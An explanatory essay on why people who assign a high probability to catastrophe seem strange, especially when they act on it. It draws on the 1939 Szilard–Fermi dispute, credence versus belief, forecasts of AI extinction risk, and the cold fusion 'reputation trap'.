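# The strangeness dilemma: holding an unusual probability of catastrophe, and acting on it

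## What is the strangeness dilemma?

Some people assign a far higher probability than most of those around them to a catastrophe such as an epidemic, an asteroid impact, a nuclear war or the loss of control over artificial intelligence. They tend to seem odd when they state the number, and odder when they change how they live because of it. "Strangeness dilemma" describes their position, but it is not an established term in philosophy or psychology. Three physicists faced most of the position's difficulties during a short conversation in New York in early 1939.

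A few weeks earlier, chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits in two when it absorbs a neutron. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee without a university post, saw that if the split also released neutrons, they could split more nuclei, and that this chain reaction might be used to make a bomb. He wanted physicists to keep any such finding from Germany, so he asked Isidor Rabi, a professor at Columbia University, to raise the matter with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there.

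Rabi reported that Fermi's reply was "Nuts!" Rabi could not say why, so he and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask. According to Szilard's recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi then conceded "the remote possibility that neutrons may be emitted", which could lead to a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said, "Well, 10 per cent." Rabi answered that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He added that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying, he would get excited about it.

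Szilard is the only source for the wording. His *Reminiscences* (1968), another printing of the same text, comes from tapes that his wife made of his conversations with visitors, apparently around 1960, some years after Fermi's death. Letters from 1939 support his account of the quarrel. On 2 February he was already writing to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, about withholding results. Fermi's ten per cent referred to neutrons and a chain reaction. For anyone to die, there would also have to be a working bomb and an enemy willing to use it, so Rabi's "if" was a substantial condition.

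"We both wanted to be conservative," Szilard said of himself and Fermi, but Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the chain reaction would happen and prepare for it. They were guarding against different errors. A false positive means taking seriously a danger or opportunity that turns out not to be real, as when a physicist announces a chain reaction that never comes. A false negative means dismissing one that turns out to be real. Szilard, who had German physicists in mind, feared a false negative more.

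Assigning a probability to a catastrophe and acting on it are easy to separate here, though ordinary talk treats them as one step. Rabi did not dispute Fermi's probability, but he objected that Fermi did nothing about it.

Within weeks, experiments had removed much of the disagreement about the probability. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and a colleague, Walter Zinn, saw the neutrons in a single afternoon's work at Columbia, and Fermi borrowed their neutron source and saw them too. Szilard still wanted to hold the result back, and Fermi wanted to publish it. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002), a memoir by a physicist who knew both men, quotes Szilard's later verdict that they rarely disagreed about science but disagreed from the start about "principles of action in the face of the approaching war". This slightly overstates their scientific agreement, since by Byers's own account Fermi did not believe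 until 1941 that anyone could build a bomb. Their disagreement about the probability had still narrowed a great deal, while their disagreement about secrecy had not.

### The dilemma

An advocate here is someone who tells other people that a catastrophe is likely enough to deserve a response. If she lives as before, listeners doubt her sincerity, since they suppose that a person who meant it would have changed something. If she acts, they doubt her judgement. Either way, they have found a reason to discount her estimate of the probability without examining the grounds for it.

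Szilard met something close to both halves within two months. The historian Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs what happened to his letter to Joliot. Szilard had written that he might send a cable later, if the Americans agreed on any steps. Weeks went by without one, and Joliot's group concluded that he had probably dropped the idea. They published. Then, at the end of March, a cable did come, drafted by Szilard and another refugee physicist, Victor Weisskopf, with a definite request to delay further papers. Now the French could scarcely believe in the scheme, because it was unprecedented and because, so far as they knew, only two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were pushing it. (They had other reasons for refusing. They feared that rivals would overtake them, they needed money for work on nuclear power, and they doubted that anyone could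 keep the secret. So the oddity of the request explains only part of the refusal.)

Action can also raise doubts about motive. In the mid-1930s Szilard patented his idea for a chain reaction because a patent was his only means of controlling its use, but leading physicists in Britain suspected that he was after money. He also predicted, in a 1935 letter quoted by Weart, that many people would think action premature until it was too late to act.

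### Credence, belief and expected value

The dilemma does not arise with an ordinary medical risk. Suppose a woman finds a lump, and her doctor tells her there is a ten per cent chance that it is cancer. She books a biopsy, and nobody thinks her odd or asks whether she really believes the estimate.

Her *credence* that the lump is cancer is 0.1. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. *Outright belief* is simply taking a claim to be true. Jackson illustrates the difference in *The relationship between belief and credence* (2020). She believes both that one and one make two and that tomorrow will be sunny, but her credence is about 0.9999 in the first claim and about 0.9 in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* calls outright belief "full" belief and credence "partial" belief.

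Whether the woman should have a biopsy depends on the *expected value* of each choice, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an undetected cancer has a value of −100 to her, the worry and discomfort of a biopsy have a value of −1, and a cancer found now is fully curable. If she does nothing, the expected value is 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0, or −10. If she has the biopsy, she loses 1 whatever the result, so the expected value is −1. With these made-up numbers, the biopsy would be worth having if her chance of cancer were above one in a hundred, which is the threshold probability.

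Nine in ten women in her position will learn that the lump was harmless. Those nine will have produced a false positive, in the sense given above, without making a mistake.

If you ask the woman with the lump whether she has cancer, she will say "Probably not", and she may even say she believes she doesn't. According to the Lockean thesis, a person ought to believe a claim outright exactly when she has a rationally high credence in it. If her 0.9 credence that the lump is harmless counts as high, she ought to believe that it is harmless, and she ought to have the biopsy anyway. Fermi could likewise have believed outright that uranium would never sustain a chain reaction and still have helped Szilard keep quiet about the possibility.

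The thesis is contentious. Jackson illustrates the standard difficulty with a fair lottery of a hundred tickets. Each ticket holder has a credence of 0.99 that their ticket will lose, yet it cannot be right to conclude that every ticket will lose. Some philosophers let the threshold for belief vary with the stakes. Rabi's retort fits that idea rather well, since a one-in-ten chance is small enough to ignore when planning a picnic but not when dealing with pneumonia.

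The distinction matters to the advocate because much of everyday reasoning seems to rely on outright belief. Jackson reports an argument by the philosopher Julia Staffel that the purpose of outright beliefs is to let people with limited time and memory rule out small chances of error. A listener who reasons this way may hear "ten per cent" and treat it as "no". Or he may see the advocate take precautions and assume she is certain that the catastrophe is coming, which is a stronger claim than any she has made. When Szilard sought money for his neutron experiment from his wealthy friends, they wanted to know just how sure he was that it would work. He then tried an inventor of more modest means, who asked how much he needed and wrote a cheque for $2,000.

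### Where an advocate and a listener may part

Whether it is reasonable to dismiss the advocate depends on what she and her listener disagree about. They may disagree about the probability itself, what follows from it, or whether she is the person who should act. The 1939 story includes all three disagreements, and people who retell it do not always have the same one in mind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of AI, thinks Fermi's mistake was the probability he chose. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he argues that Fermi had no physical reason to put the chance of a chain reaction as low as one in ten, because a chain reaction was the natural projection from what physicists already knew. He suspects that Fermi made the figure up while playing the part of the solemn doubter. Yudkowsky therefore rejects the usual moral, that one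 should multiply small chances by large stakes, because he thinks Fermi should never have considered the chance small.

This is hard on Fermi. According to Weart, Fermi saw at once what an explosive chain reaction would do, but thought a splitting nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons to sustain one. His doubt rested on physics, and the margin did turn out to be thin. The Columbia group first estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible; the true figure is about 2.5. Fermi and others also doubted the bomb, and Weart considers them entirely correct about the bomb physicists then had in mind, a mass of many tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet thought seriously about separating out the rare isotope or making plutonium. A single outcome also cannot show that the ten per cent figure was wrong, because events with a ten per cent chance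 still happen one time in ten.

In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to their book about AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer a reply of sorts, which is that people can always find plausible arguments against things that turn out to be true. That is true, but people can also find plausible arguments for false things, as Szilard had. He had earlier identified beryllium as a possible source of a chain reaction and argued to the physicist Patrick Blackett that they should get a large mass of it. Beryllium proved to be stable, and Szilard had been misled by an incorrect published figure for the mass of helium. A colleague who doubted him in 1934 was right about the physics they were considering at the time.

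Rabi accepted ten per cent for the sake of argument but denied that it justified doing nothing. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same argument about AI. Its author puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at about one per cent, well below the 10, 20 or 50 per cent that people working on AI safety often gave when asked, but the essay still calls for heavy regulation. One per cent, it points out, is roughly the chance that a given person has red hair, and people reason about chances of that size all the time.

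People can agree that a chance deserves some response and still disagree about which one. A listener might accept Fermi's ten per cent, agree with Rabi that it was alarming, and still think that Szilard's remedy, secrecy, was a bad one. Niels Bohr, like the French, doubted that secrecy could keep important results from German experts, and many scientists thought it would damage science. The record of secrecy is mixed. Fermi got his way at first, and Columbia published in April 1939. A year later Szilard succeeded in withholding a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists, working without that result, got the figure wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy hydrogen, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publication might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war, and that degree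 of caution seems about right.

A listener can accept everything else and still ask who should act. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who shared Szilard's fears, said that the matter was too serious for a few physicists to handle on their own responsibility and that they had to inform the government. Rabi urged Szilard to give way on secrecy partly because Szilard stood alone in the Columbia group and his position there would otherwise become impossible. In June 1940 an official dissolved a uranium committee at its first meeting, for fear that Congress might one day ask why the government had spent money on advice from people who were not long-standing American citizens.

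Doubts about a person can also affect the probability a listener gives to that person's claim. Yudkowsky gives the example of a listener who puts Szilard into the class of "people who think the fate of the world depends on them", notes that such people are seldom right, and so lowers the probability of a chain reaction. Szilard's membership of that class is some evidence about how well he reasons but none about how many neutrons uranium gives off, and it adds little once someone has checked his reasoning or run the experiment.

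An answer that helps with one of these disagreements can be useless in another. In October 1939 Szilard asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite and promised to return it undamaged. Its director of research, W. F. Barrett, said that he was a gambling man himself, but that Szilard was asking him to gamble with the stockholders' money. He also asked about practical applications, and Szilard admitted it was too early to name any. Szilard thought the trouble was that he was a foreigner and not a well-known physicist, so he invited Barrett to lunch with the head of Columbia's physics department and with Fermi, who had a Nobel Prize. Barrett replied that he would be out of town, and that the company would sell graphite but not lend it.

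## Why does an unusual probability of catastrophe sound odd?

Fermi's ten per cent concerned something that two physicists could test in an afternoon, but the probabilities that sound odd today mostly concern events that have never happened and that nobody could test in a trial. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe during the next century at one in six, counting both human extinction and any other disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Someone who hears that figure can fairly ask how Ord knows that it isn't one in sixty, or one in six thousand.

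### What one in six could mean

On the traditional, frequentist account, a probability is how often something happens over many repetitions. A fair die shows a three on about one roll in six. Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, applies the same test to weather forecasters. If a forecaster is good, it rains on about one in six of the days for which she gave a one in six chance of rain. Humanity can go extinct only once, so there is no series of extinctions to count.

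Some causes of extinction leave other evidence we can use to estimate their probability. Jean-Marc Salotti used the history of large impacts on the Moon to estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in the next hundred years, and got about 1 in 300 million. Ord's figure for asteroids is 1 in a million. These estimates differ by a factor of 300, even though asteroids are probably the best understood of these dangers.

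On the Bayesian account, a probability is a credence, an expression of what someone knows and expects. Stern suggests reading Ord's credences as a ranking, with asteroids (1 in a million) well below climate change (1 in 1,000), and climate change well below AI that does not share human aims (1 in 10). But a ranking is not enough. A government could use it to decide which danger to worry about first, but not whether any of them is worth spending money on, because expected value depends on the probabilities themselves. Similarly, learning only that cancer was likelier than shingles would not have helped the woman with the lump.

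Ord offers his figures only as indications of the order of magnitude, which is often enough for a decision. But Stern is right that nobody can check whether they are well calibrated, meaning whether things Ord gives a one in ten chance happen about a tenth of the time. Stern suspects that "1 in 6" caught on because of its size, since people might ignore 1 in 100 and might take 1 in 3 for apocalyptic raving. He offers no data for this guess about psychology.

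### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, that people have forgotten to ask for evidence when a forecast is about AI. If the two of them announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, you would ask for their evidence. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory, or trust in the forecaster's own judgement. They argue that all three fail for extinction by AI.

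Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. Insurers have some choice about which drivers count as similar, but this might shift the estimate by only a fifth or so, a difference they can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate this way. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but a forecaster could compare the case with other failed negotiations or with other countries' withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have tried reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps estimate whether people will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

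A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use their frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a machine with general intelligence would need by assuming it would need about as much as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and even if it were correct, it would not show whether people could control the machine.

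That leaves judgement, on which forecasters disagree widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and good records in general forecasting, argued for months. The organisers paid participants for persuading others. The median expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The table compares these estimates with Ord's and Salotti's and lists the event each one refers to.

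| Who | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salotti | Extinction from an asteroid | Next century | 1 in 300 million |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from an asteroid | Next century | 1 in 1 million |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from climate change | Next century | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI | Next century | 1 in 10 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from any cause | Next century | 1 in 6 |
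| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38%; a quarter said 1% or more |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | Median 3%; a quarter said 12% or more, a quarter 0.25% or less |

Ord's figure for AI should be somewhat higher than the tournament's because his also covers disasters that people survive. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a less obvious difference between questions. An estimate for AI has to account for what people will do, since the same companies that make AI more capable also work on making it controllable. An estimate for asteroids can leave that out because the asteroid is coming whatever people do. So a forecaster may give a low number for AI because she expects governments to regulate it heavily, and it would be a mistake to quote that number as a reason not to regulate.

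Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at ten per cent is therefore well within the range of the tournament's experts, even if the figure sounds odd to other people. Narayanan and Kapoor would not find this reassuring, because they argue that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They also note that few participants changed their minds during the tournament, despite the financial incentives, and that a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in general outlook that had little to do with AI. Averaging the answers, as the organisation AI Impacts does in its surveys of AI researchers, would help only if some forecasters' estimates were too high and others' were too low.

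Track records do not settle whom to trust, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a number below 1 per cent. When the true chance is one in a million, she is wrong by a factor of 10,000, but it would be almost impossible to detect this from her track record. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, her floor (ε, here 0.01) affects only a fraction ε of the questions. On those, it worsens her logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, by an amount of order ε. Her average score is therefore worse by an amount of order ε², while luck moves the score on each question far more. Telling the two forecasters apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions, or a hundred million. With the Brier score, another common measure, it takes about a trillion.

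Those totals are for two forecasters who answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and a rough calculation for the logarithmic score gives a requirement of about a hundred thousand questions. That is still far more than a forecaster could answer in a career, so the argument still holds.

### Deciding without a good number

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of extinction, which is a narrower claim than their essay's title may suggest. They say the forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision makers, but a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore expect anyone who wants to restrict AI to justify the number behind the restriction, and for the same reason they decline to discuss why forecasters might be guessing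 too low. This is a reasonable view about who owes whom an explanation, but it doesn't apply to someone who uses her own estimate to decide how to live.

Governments still have to decide whether to restrict AI development. Another reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, still less that they are likely to make extinction more probable, and they claim both. This objection seems correct. Any restriction is justified only above some probability of catastrophe, and a government that leaves AI alone is acting as if the probability were below that threshold. It may have good reasons for doing so, including the value it places on freedom, but it is still relying on an implicit estimate.

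Even people who distrust estimates of the probability of catastrophe find them hard to avoid. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because she put the chance of disaster from AI at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust such estimates, remark that this is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, which implies a limit of roughly 0.015 per cent.

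Uncertainty about a risk doesn't make the risk smaller, though it can feel as if it should. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 10 per cent, 0.1 per cent or 0.001 per cent, depending on which of three theories is true. The middle value is 0.1 per cent, but her overall credence should be the average, about 3.4 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the usual scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the average, and they count this among the reasons why published estimates may be too high. But the average is the right number for someone deciding what to do, because it is the one used to calculate expected value. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly object to the 10 per cent theory if nobody has given a good reason to take it seriously.

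They recommend that governments adopt policies that help however large the risk turns out to be. Such policies are attractive where they exist. The same commenter agrees, and adds that the policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high.

### Dismissing a claim unheard

Most people who hear a strange probability dismiss it without thinking about reference classes, often before they have heard the argument. There is a respectable case for doing so, because people have predicted the end of the world many times. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected the Second Coming in October 1844, and the broadcaster Harold Camping announced Judgement Day for 21 May 2011. A listener who dismissed every such prediction without hearing the argument would have been right every time.

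The record of failed predictions is weaker evidence against warnings of human extinction than it looks. Anyone alive to check it will find that every past prediction of extinction was wrong, however good or bad the forecasters were. Failed predictions of famines and epidemics are better evidence, because people would have survived to record the correct ones. Miller and Camping also gave dates for the end of the world, whereas an advocate who puts the probability of catastrophe at ten per cent thinks it probably won't happen.

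Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, gives a better defence of the listener. A friend had complained to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about reasoning, that many people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, because they won't accept a conclusion even when shown a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed at first, but later decided that it would be a terrible idea for people to acquire this skill. He had once been convinced by the books of Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit a theory of cosmic disasters, then by the rebuttals, and then by Velikovsky's replies. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones, so it meant very little that an argument had convinced him, and he did better to go along with the historians.

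How far a persuasive argument should move a listener depends on how often false claims come with one too. Suppose he starts with a credence of 1 per cent in some alarming claim, and that nine in ten true claims of this kind come with an argument he would find persuasive. If only one in twenty false claims does too, a persuasive argument should raise his credence to about 15 per cent. If six in ten false claims do, it should raise it only to about 1.5 per cent. The starting figure is arbitrary, and a different one would change both results. A specialist who is good at spotting bad arguments is in the first position, and most of us, on most subjects, are in the second. So two people can reasonably respond to the same argument very differently. An advocate who has spent years on her subject may forget this and think a layman stupid for being unmoved.

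But the layman in this example still has a credence of 1.5 per cent, which is higher than the threshold at which the woman with the lump should have had her biopsy. He can be unpersuaded by the claim without being sure it's false. His policy also assumes that specialists have examined the argument, so he doesn't have to. If they too dismissed the claim unheard because it sounded just as silly to them, his confidence in them is misplaced.

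### The reputation trap

Huw Price, a philosopher of science, thinks this happens often enough to be dangerous. In 2012 he was planning the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Price (2022) recalls in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that he told Rees people regarded some of the risks they wanted to study as "a bit flakey", and Rees replied that this was why the project mattered. Serious dangers might be going unstudied because scientists were embarrassed to study them. The centre was meant to be a "reputational counterweight". Its founders would use Cambridge's good name to make neglected risks respectable enough to study, and then find out which deserved attention.

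Price's main example of the problem is a possible missed opportunity rather than a danger. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a University of Utah press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion on a table top. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and had measured more heat at their palladium electrode than they thought chemistry could explain. Fusion reactors normally need temperatures hotter than the centre of the sun. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) describes what followed. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the result, and most failed. Physicists from the California Institute of Technology attacked it at a meeting on 1 May. In November a US Department of Energy panel delivered a largely negative report, and "cold fusion" became a byword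 for bad science.

Price objects to how scientists have treated the evidence for cold fusion since 1989, though he does not say that physicists should have believed Fleischmann and Pons at the time. He says scientists ignore new results because they consider cold fusion pseudoscience, and they consider it pseudoscience because attempts to repeat the experiment failed in 1989. But a failure to repeat an experiment is only provisional evidence, and a later success should reopen the question. Price calls this situation a reputation trap because scientists who approach the subject with an open mind risk their own reputations.

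The reasoning is less circular than he says. If many careful people have looked for an effect and not found it, the next person who claims to have found it is more likely to have made a mistake. It is sensible to say so before reading the paper, but the reasoning becomes circular if nobody ever reads it.

That does seem to have happened to some extent. In 2009 the television programme *60 Minutes* asked Robert Duncan, an expert on measuring energy at the University of Missouri, to inspect a cold fusion laboratory in Israel. At first he thought cold fusion had been debunked, but after two days there he decided that the extra heat was real and said so on air. According to Messinger and colleagues, a prominent professor then phoned him angrily, refused to go through the data with him, and called people like him charlatans. Price reports a smaller case. A science journalist wanted to include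 one of Price's articles on cold fusion in an anthology of Australian science writing, but a physicist on the committee vetoed it.

The trap can also make a field worse. David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist with friends on both sides of the cold fusion dispute, wrote in 1994 that journals almost never published papers on the subject, so the papers escaped the criticism that referees normally provide. The researchers felt besieged and were reluctant to criticise each other in front of their opponents, and crackpots flourished. By then outsiders had better grounds for distrusting the field than in 1989, partly because their own distrust had made it worse.

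Price argues that cold fusion deserves attention anyway, because wrongly dismissing it would be worse than wrongly investigating it. If it is an illusion, investigators lose some time and money, but if it is real and nobody investigates, the world goes without a clean source of energy that it badly needs. He calls this principle "big bang, low bar", and for cold fusion he sets the bar at a probability of 5 per cent.

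The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne disagrees in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True. He replies that scientists rushed to repeat the experiment and failed often enough to justify their verdict, and that nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion ought to produce. He also thinks there is an "anti-reputation trap", since the first person to confirm cold fusion would win a Nobel Prize. And he says that cranks who think they are Galileo greatly outnumber the real Galileos whom the establishment wrongly ignored.

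The point about gamma rays is good, though defenders of cold fusion answer that the reaction may work in an unfamiliar way. The Nobel Prize is a weaker incentive than Coyne suggests. A scientist who thinks cold fusion has a 2 per cent chance of being real has at most a 2 per cent chance of the prize, and she may lose her colleagues' respect as soon as they hear what she is working on.

Cranks are a real difficulty for Price, as he partly admits. The application that won the Cambridge centre its funding for this work conceded that far more fringe ideas have come to nothing than have proved right. One of Coyne's readers pointed out that funders always have more proposals than money, so they have to consider how likely each is to succeed as well as what success would be worth. Google later spent a reported $10 million or so on a serious investigation of cold fusion. Doing the same for a hundred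 fringe ideas would cost a billion dollars. High stakes don't distinguish cold fusion from perpetual motion machines, whose inventors also promise free energy. Only evidence can put cold fusion above the 5 per cent bar and leave those machines below it.

In 2004 the Department of Energy asked eighteen reviewers to assess a survey of cold fusion research, written by researchers in the field. A third of the reviewers found the evidence for nuclear reactions at least somewhat convincing, and nearly all the reviewers agreed that agencies should consider funding individual, well-designed proposals. As Messinger and colleagues say, pseudoscience gets very different treatment. The review still fell far short of showing that cold fusion exists.

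### What became of cold fusion

Price came back to the subject in 2011, when a physicist friend joked about how many laws of physics were being broken in Italy that year. One Italian team had apparently recorded neutrinos travelling faster than light, and an engineer called Andrea Rossi said he had a cold fusion reactor, the E-Cat, that produced useful amounts of heat. The two bet a dinner on which claim was less improbable. The friend chose the neutrinos, because respectable scientists had measured them. Price chose Rossi, because faster-than-light neutrinos would overturn relativity, whereas Rossi's claim required only an undiscovered way of releasing energy that everyone agrees is there.

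The respectable team's neutrino result soon turned out to be caused by a loose optical cable. Rossi's claim, meanwhile, seemed to grow stronger. By late 2015, teams of Swedish and Italian physicists had tested his device twice and reported far more heat than chemical reactions could explain. He had an American patent, and a one-megawatt plant was said to be running well in Florida. Price wrote that the evidence was not conclusive and that fraud was still conceivable, but he clearly expected to win the dinner they had bet.

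Others had looked harder at the tests. The physicist Ethan Siegel, whose critique Coyne summarises, pointed out that Rossi had helped load the fuel, start and stop the reactor, and remove the products. One of the supposedly independent testers was a long-time collaborator of his, and several others had worked on earlier tests. Rossi had also refused to let scientists take the device apart, even when they offered to sign confidentiality agreements.

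In 2016 the expert responsible for validating the Florida plant reported that it produced many times the energy it consumed. Rossi's financial backer, Industrial Heat, did not accept this and declined to pay him an $89 million success fee. He sued, then dropped the case in a 2017 settlement. Price went to Stockholm that November to see a demonstration of the latest E-Cat and was not convinced. In 2019 Price conceded that Rossi had not delivered and that there was evidence of dishonesty.

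By then Price had also bet several critics, at long odds, that within three years either Rossi or another inventor, Robert Godes of Brillouin Energy in California, would produce evidence that made his claims more likely than not. In March 2019 Price thought Godes had very probably done so, based on three favourable reports from a tester at the research institute SRI International. A few months later the three physicists judging the bets ruled against Price on both inventors. Price said they were more sympathetic to his weaker claim, that the field deserved serious attention.

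Google's results came out at about the same time. From 2015 the company had quietly funded about a dozen projects involving some thirty researchers. In 2019 a group of these researchers, led by the chemist Curtis Berlinguette, reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of the effects that cold fusion's supporters claim. But they had great trouble creating the conditions the effect supposedly requires, so they could not rule it out. They thought that both scepticism and more work were still justified.

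Messinger and colleagues complain that the Google teams should not have called their experiments replications. They argue that nobody had recorded the original procedures in enough detail to copy, so a null result might show only that the new experiment differed from the old one. This may be true, but it is also convenient for people who believe the original results. The Department of Energy's panel pointed out in 1989 that when even believers can't get an experiment to work reliably, they can blame any failure on unknown causes. If no negative result can count against a claim, its supporters have a weak case for asking others to fund it, however high the stakes.

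Still, Google's name made it safer for others to support cold fusion research. The European Union gave two projects a total of nearly €10 million for 2020 to 2024, and in 2023 ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for speculative research, announced about $10 million for eight more. ARPA-E emphasized detecting radiation because small amounts of unexplained heat are easy to mismeasure and do not show that anything nuclear has happened. The agency wanted either an experiment that any competent laboratory could repeat or good reason to give up.

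As of January 2026, nobody had produced an experiment that physicists generally accept or released a working reactor. Messinger and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think ordinary errors are unlikely to explain all the anomalies. They disclose that Jonah Messinger and Florian Metzler belong to a team in the ARPA-E programme; Price is the third author. They see an encouraging early sign in Karahadian and colleagues (2025), *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, which reports ARPA-E-funded experiments with particle beams at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

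The best-known recent result also used a beam. Berlinguette's group published it in August 2025, in another *Nature* paper. UBC Science's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) explains that the group fired deuterium at palladium that already contained deuterium, and used an electrochemical cell to pack in more so that the incoming particles had more to hit. The summary of the paper on Nature Asia reports that the fusion rate rose by 15 per cent on average, and that the experiment produced about a billionth of a watt from an input of 15 watts. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) therefore describes the work as unlikely to lead to a new source of energy.

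The science writer Philip Ball thinks this vindicates Berlinguette's team but not Fleischmann and Pons. Ball explains in *Has the case for fusion gone cold* that fusion already happens in an apparatus of this kind because the particles collide at high energy, and the electrochemistry only makes collisions more frequent. Fleischmann and Pons had claimed fusion without any beam. So the people who went looking for cold fusion have not found it, but they have found some interesting physics, which is roughly what Price said might happen.

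Cold fusion is a claim about what happens inside a piece of metal, so a laboratory can build the apparatus and measure it. There is much less to measure for many of the risks that the Cambridge centre studies. Participants in the 2022 tournament spent months examining each other's reasons for thinking that AI would or would not kill everyone, and most of them changed their views little. A fair hearing may therefore help someone who warns of such a risk less than she hopes.

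Berlinguette and Price agreed that cold fusion was worth investigating. Berlinguette told Ball in 2019 that until 2015 he had not known enough about it to have an opinion, and that it seemed irresponsible not to take another look. Price came to believe in it. In 2022 he gave a credence of at least 80 per cent to the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that was developing cold fusion boilers and hoped to start selling them in 2023. Three years after that date, he and his co-authors were still discussing what would follow if Clean Planet or anyone else released a prototype. Alexander's warning seems to fit Price rather well, since he is not a physicist and had spent ten years listening to the field's defenders. But his case for investigating cold fusion did not require him to believe in it, since by his own reckoning a credence of 5 per cent would have been enough.

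## Why does acting on the probability seem odder than holding it?

A funder who took Price's advice would pay for cold fusion research while thinking it 95 per cent likely to be an illusion. A true believer in cold fusion would be easier to understand, because enthusiasts are familiar. An advocate who changes how she lives over a ten per cent chance of catastrophe is like the funder, because she is acting on a possibility she thinks probably won't happen.

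### Acting without believing

The Lockean thesis ties outright belief to high credence, and on any plausible version ten per cent is too low to count as belief. So a listener who thinks in terms of outright belief takes the advocate to mean "I don't believe it, but I'm acting on it," which sounds muddled or insincere.

Acting on the probability seems odder than holding it only if belief is supposed to guide action. In decision theory, credence guides action instead. As Buchak explains in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014), a person should choose the act with the highest expected value given her credences, regardless of her beliefs.

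Buchak also argues that belief and credence respond to different features of the evidence, so belief isn't simply high credence. Suppose a blue bus hits a woman's car at night, and the Blue Bus Company runs 80 per cent of the blue buses in the city. Her credence that one of its buses hit her should be 0.8. Yet most courts would not find against the company on that evidence alone, and Buchak thinks it doesn't justify outright belief either. Now suppose the bus was green, two companies run equal numbers of green buses, and an eyewitness who is right 75 per cent of the time says it belonged to the Green Bus Company. Her credence should be lower, at 0.75, but Buchak thinks that here belief is reasonable and the woman could win her case. This is plausibly because the eyewitness's report depends on which company's bus was there, whereas the Blue Bus Company's share of the buses would be the same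 whichever company's bus hit the car.

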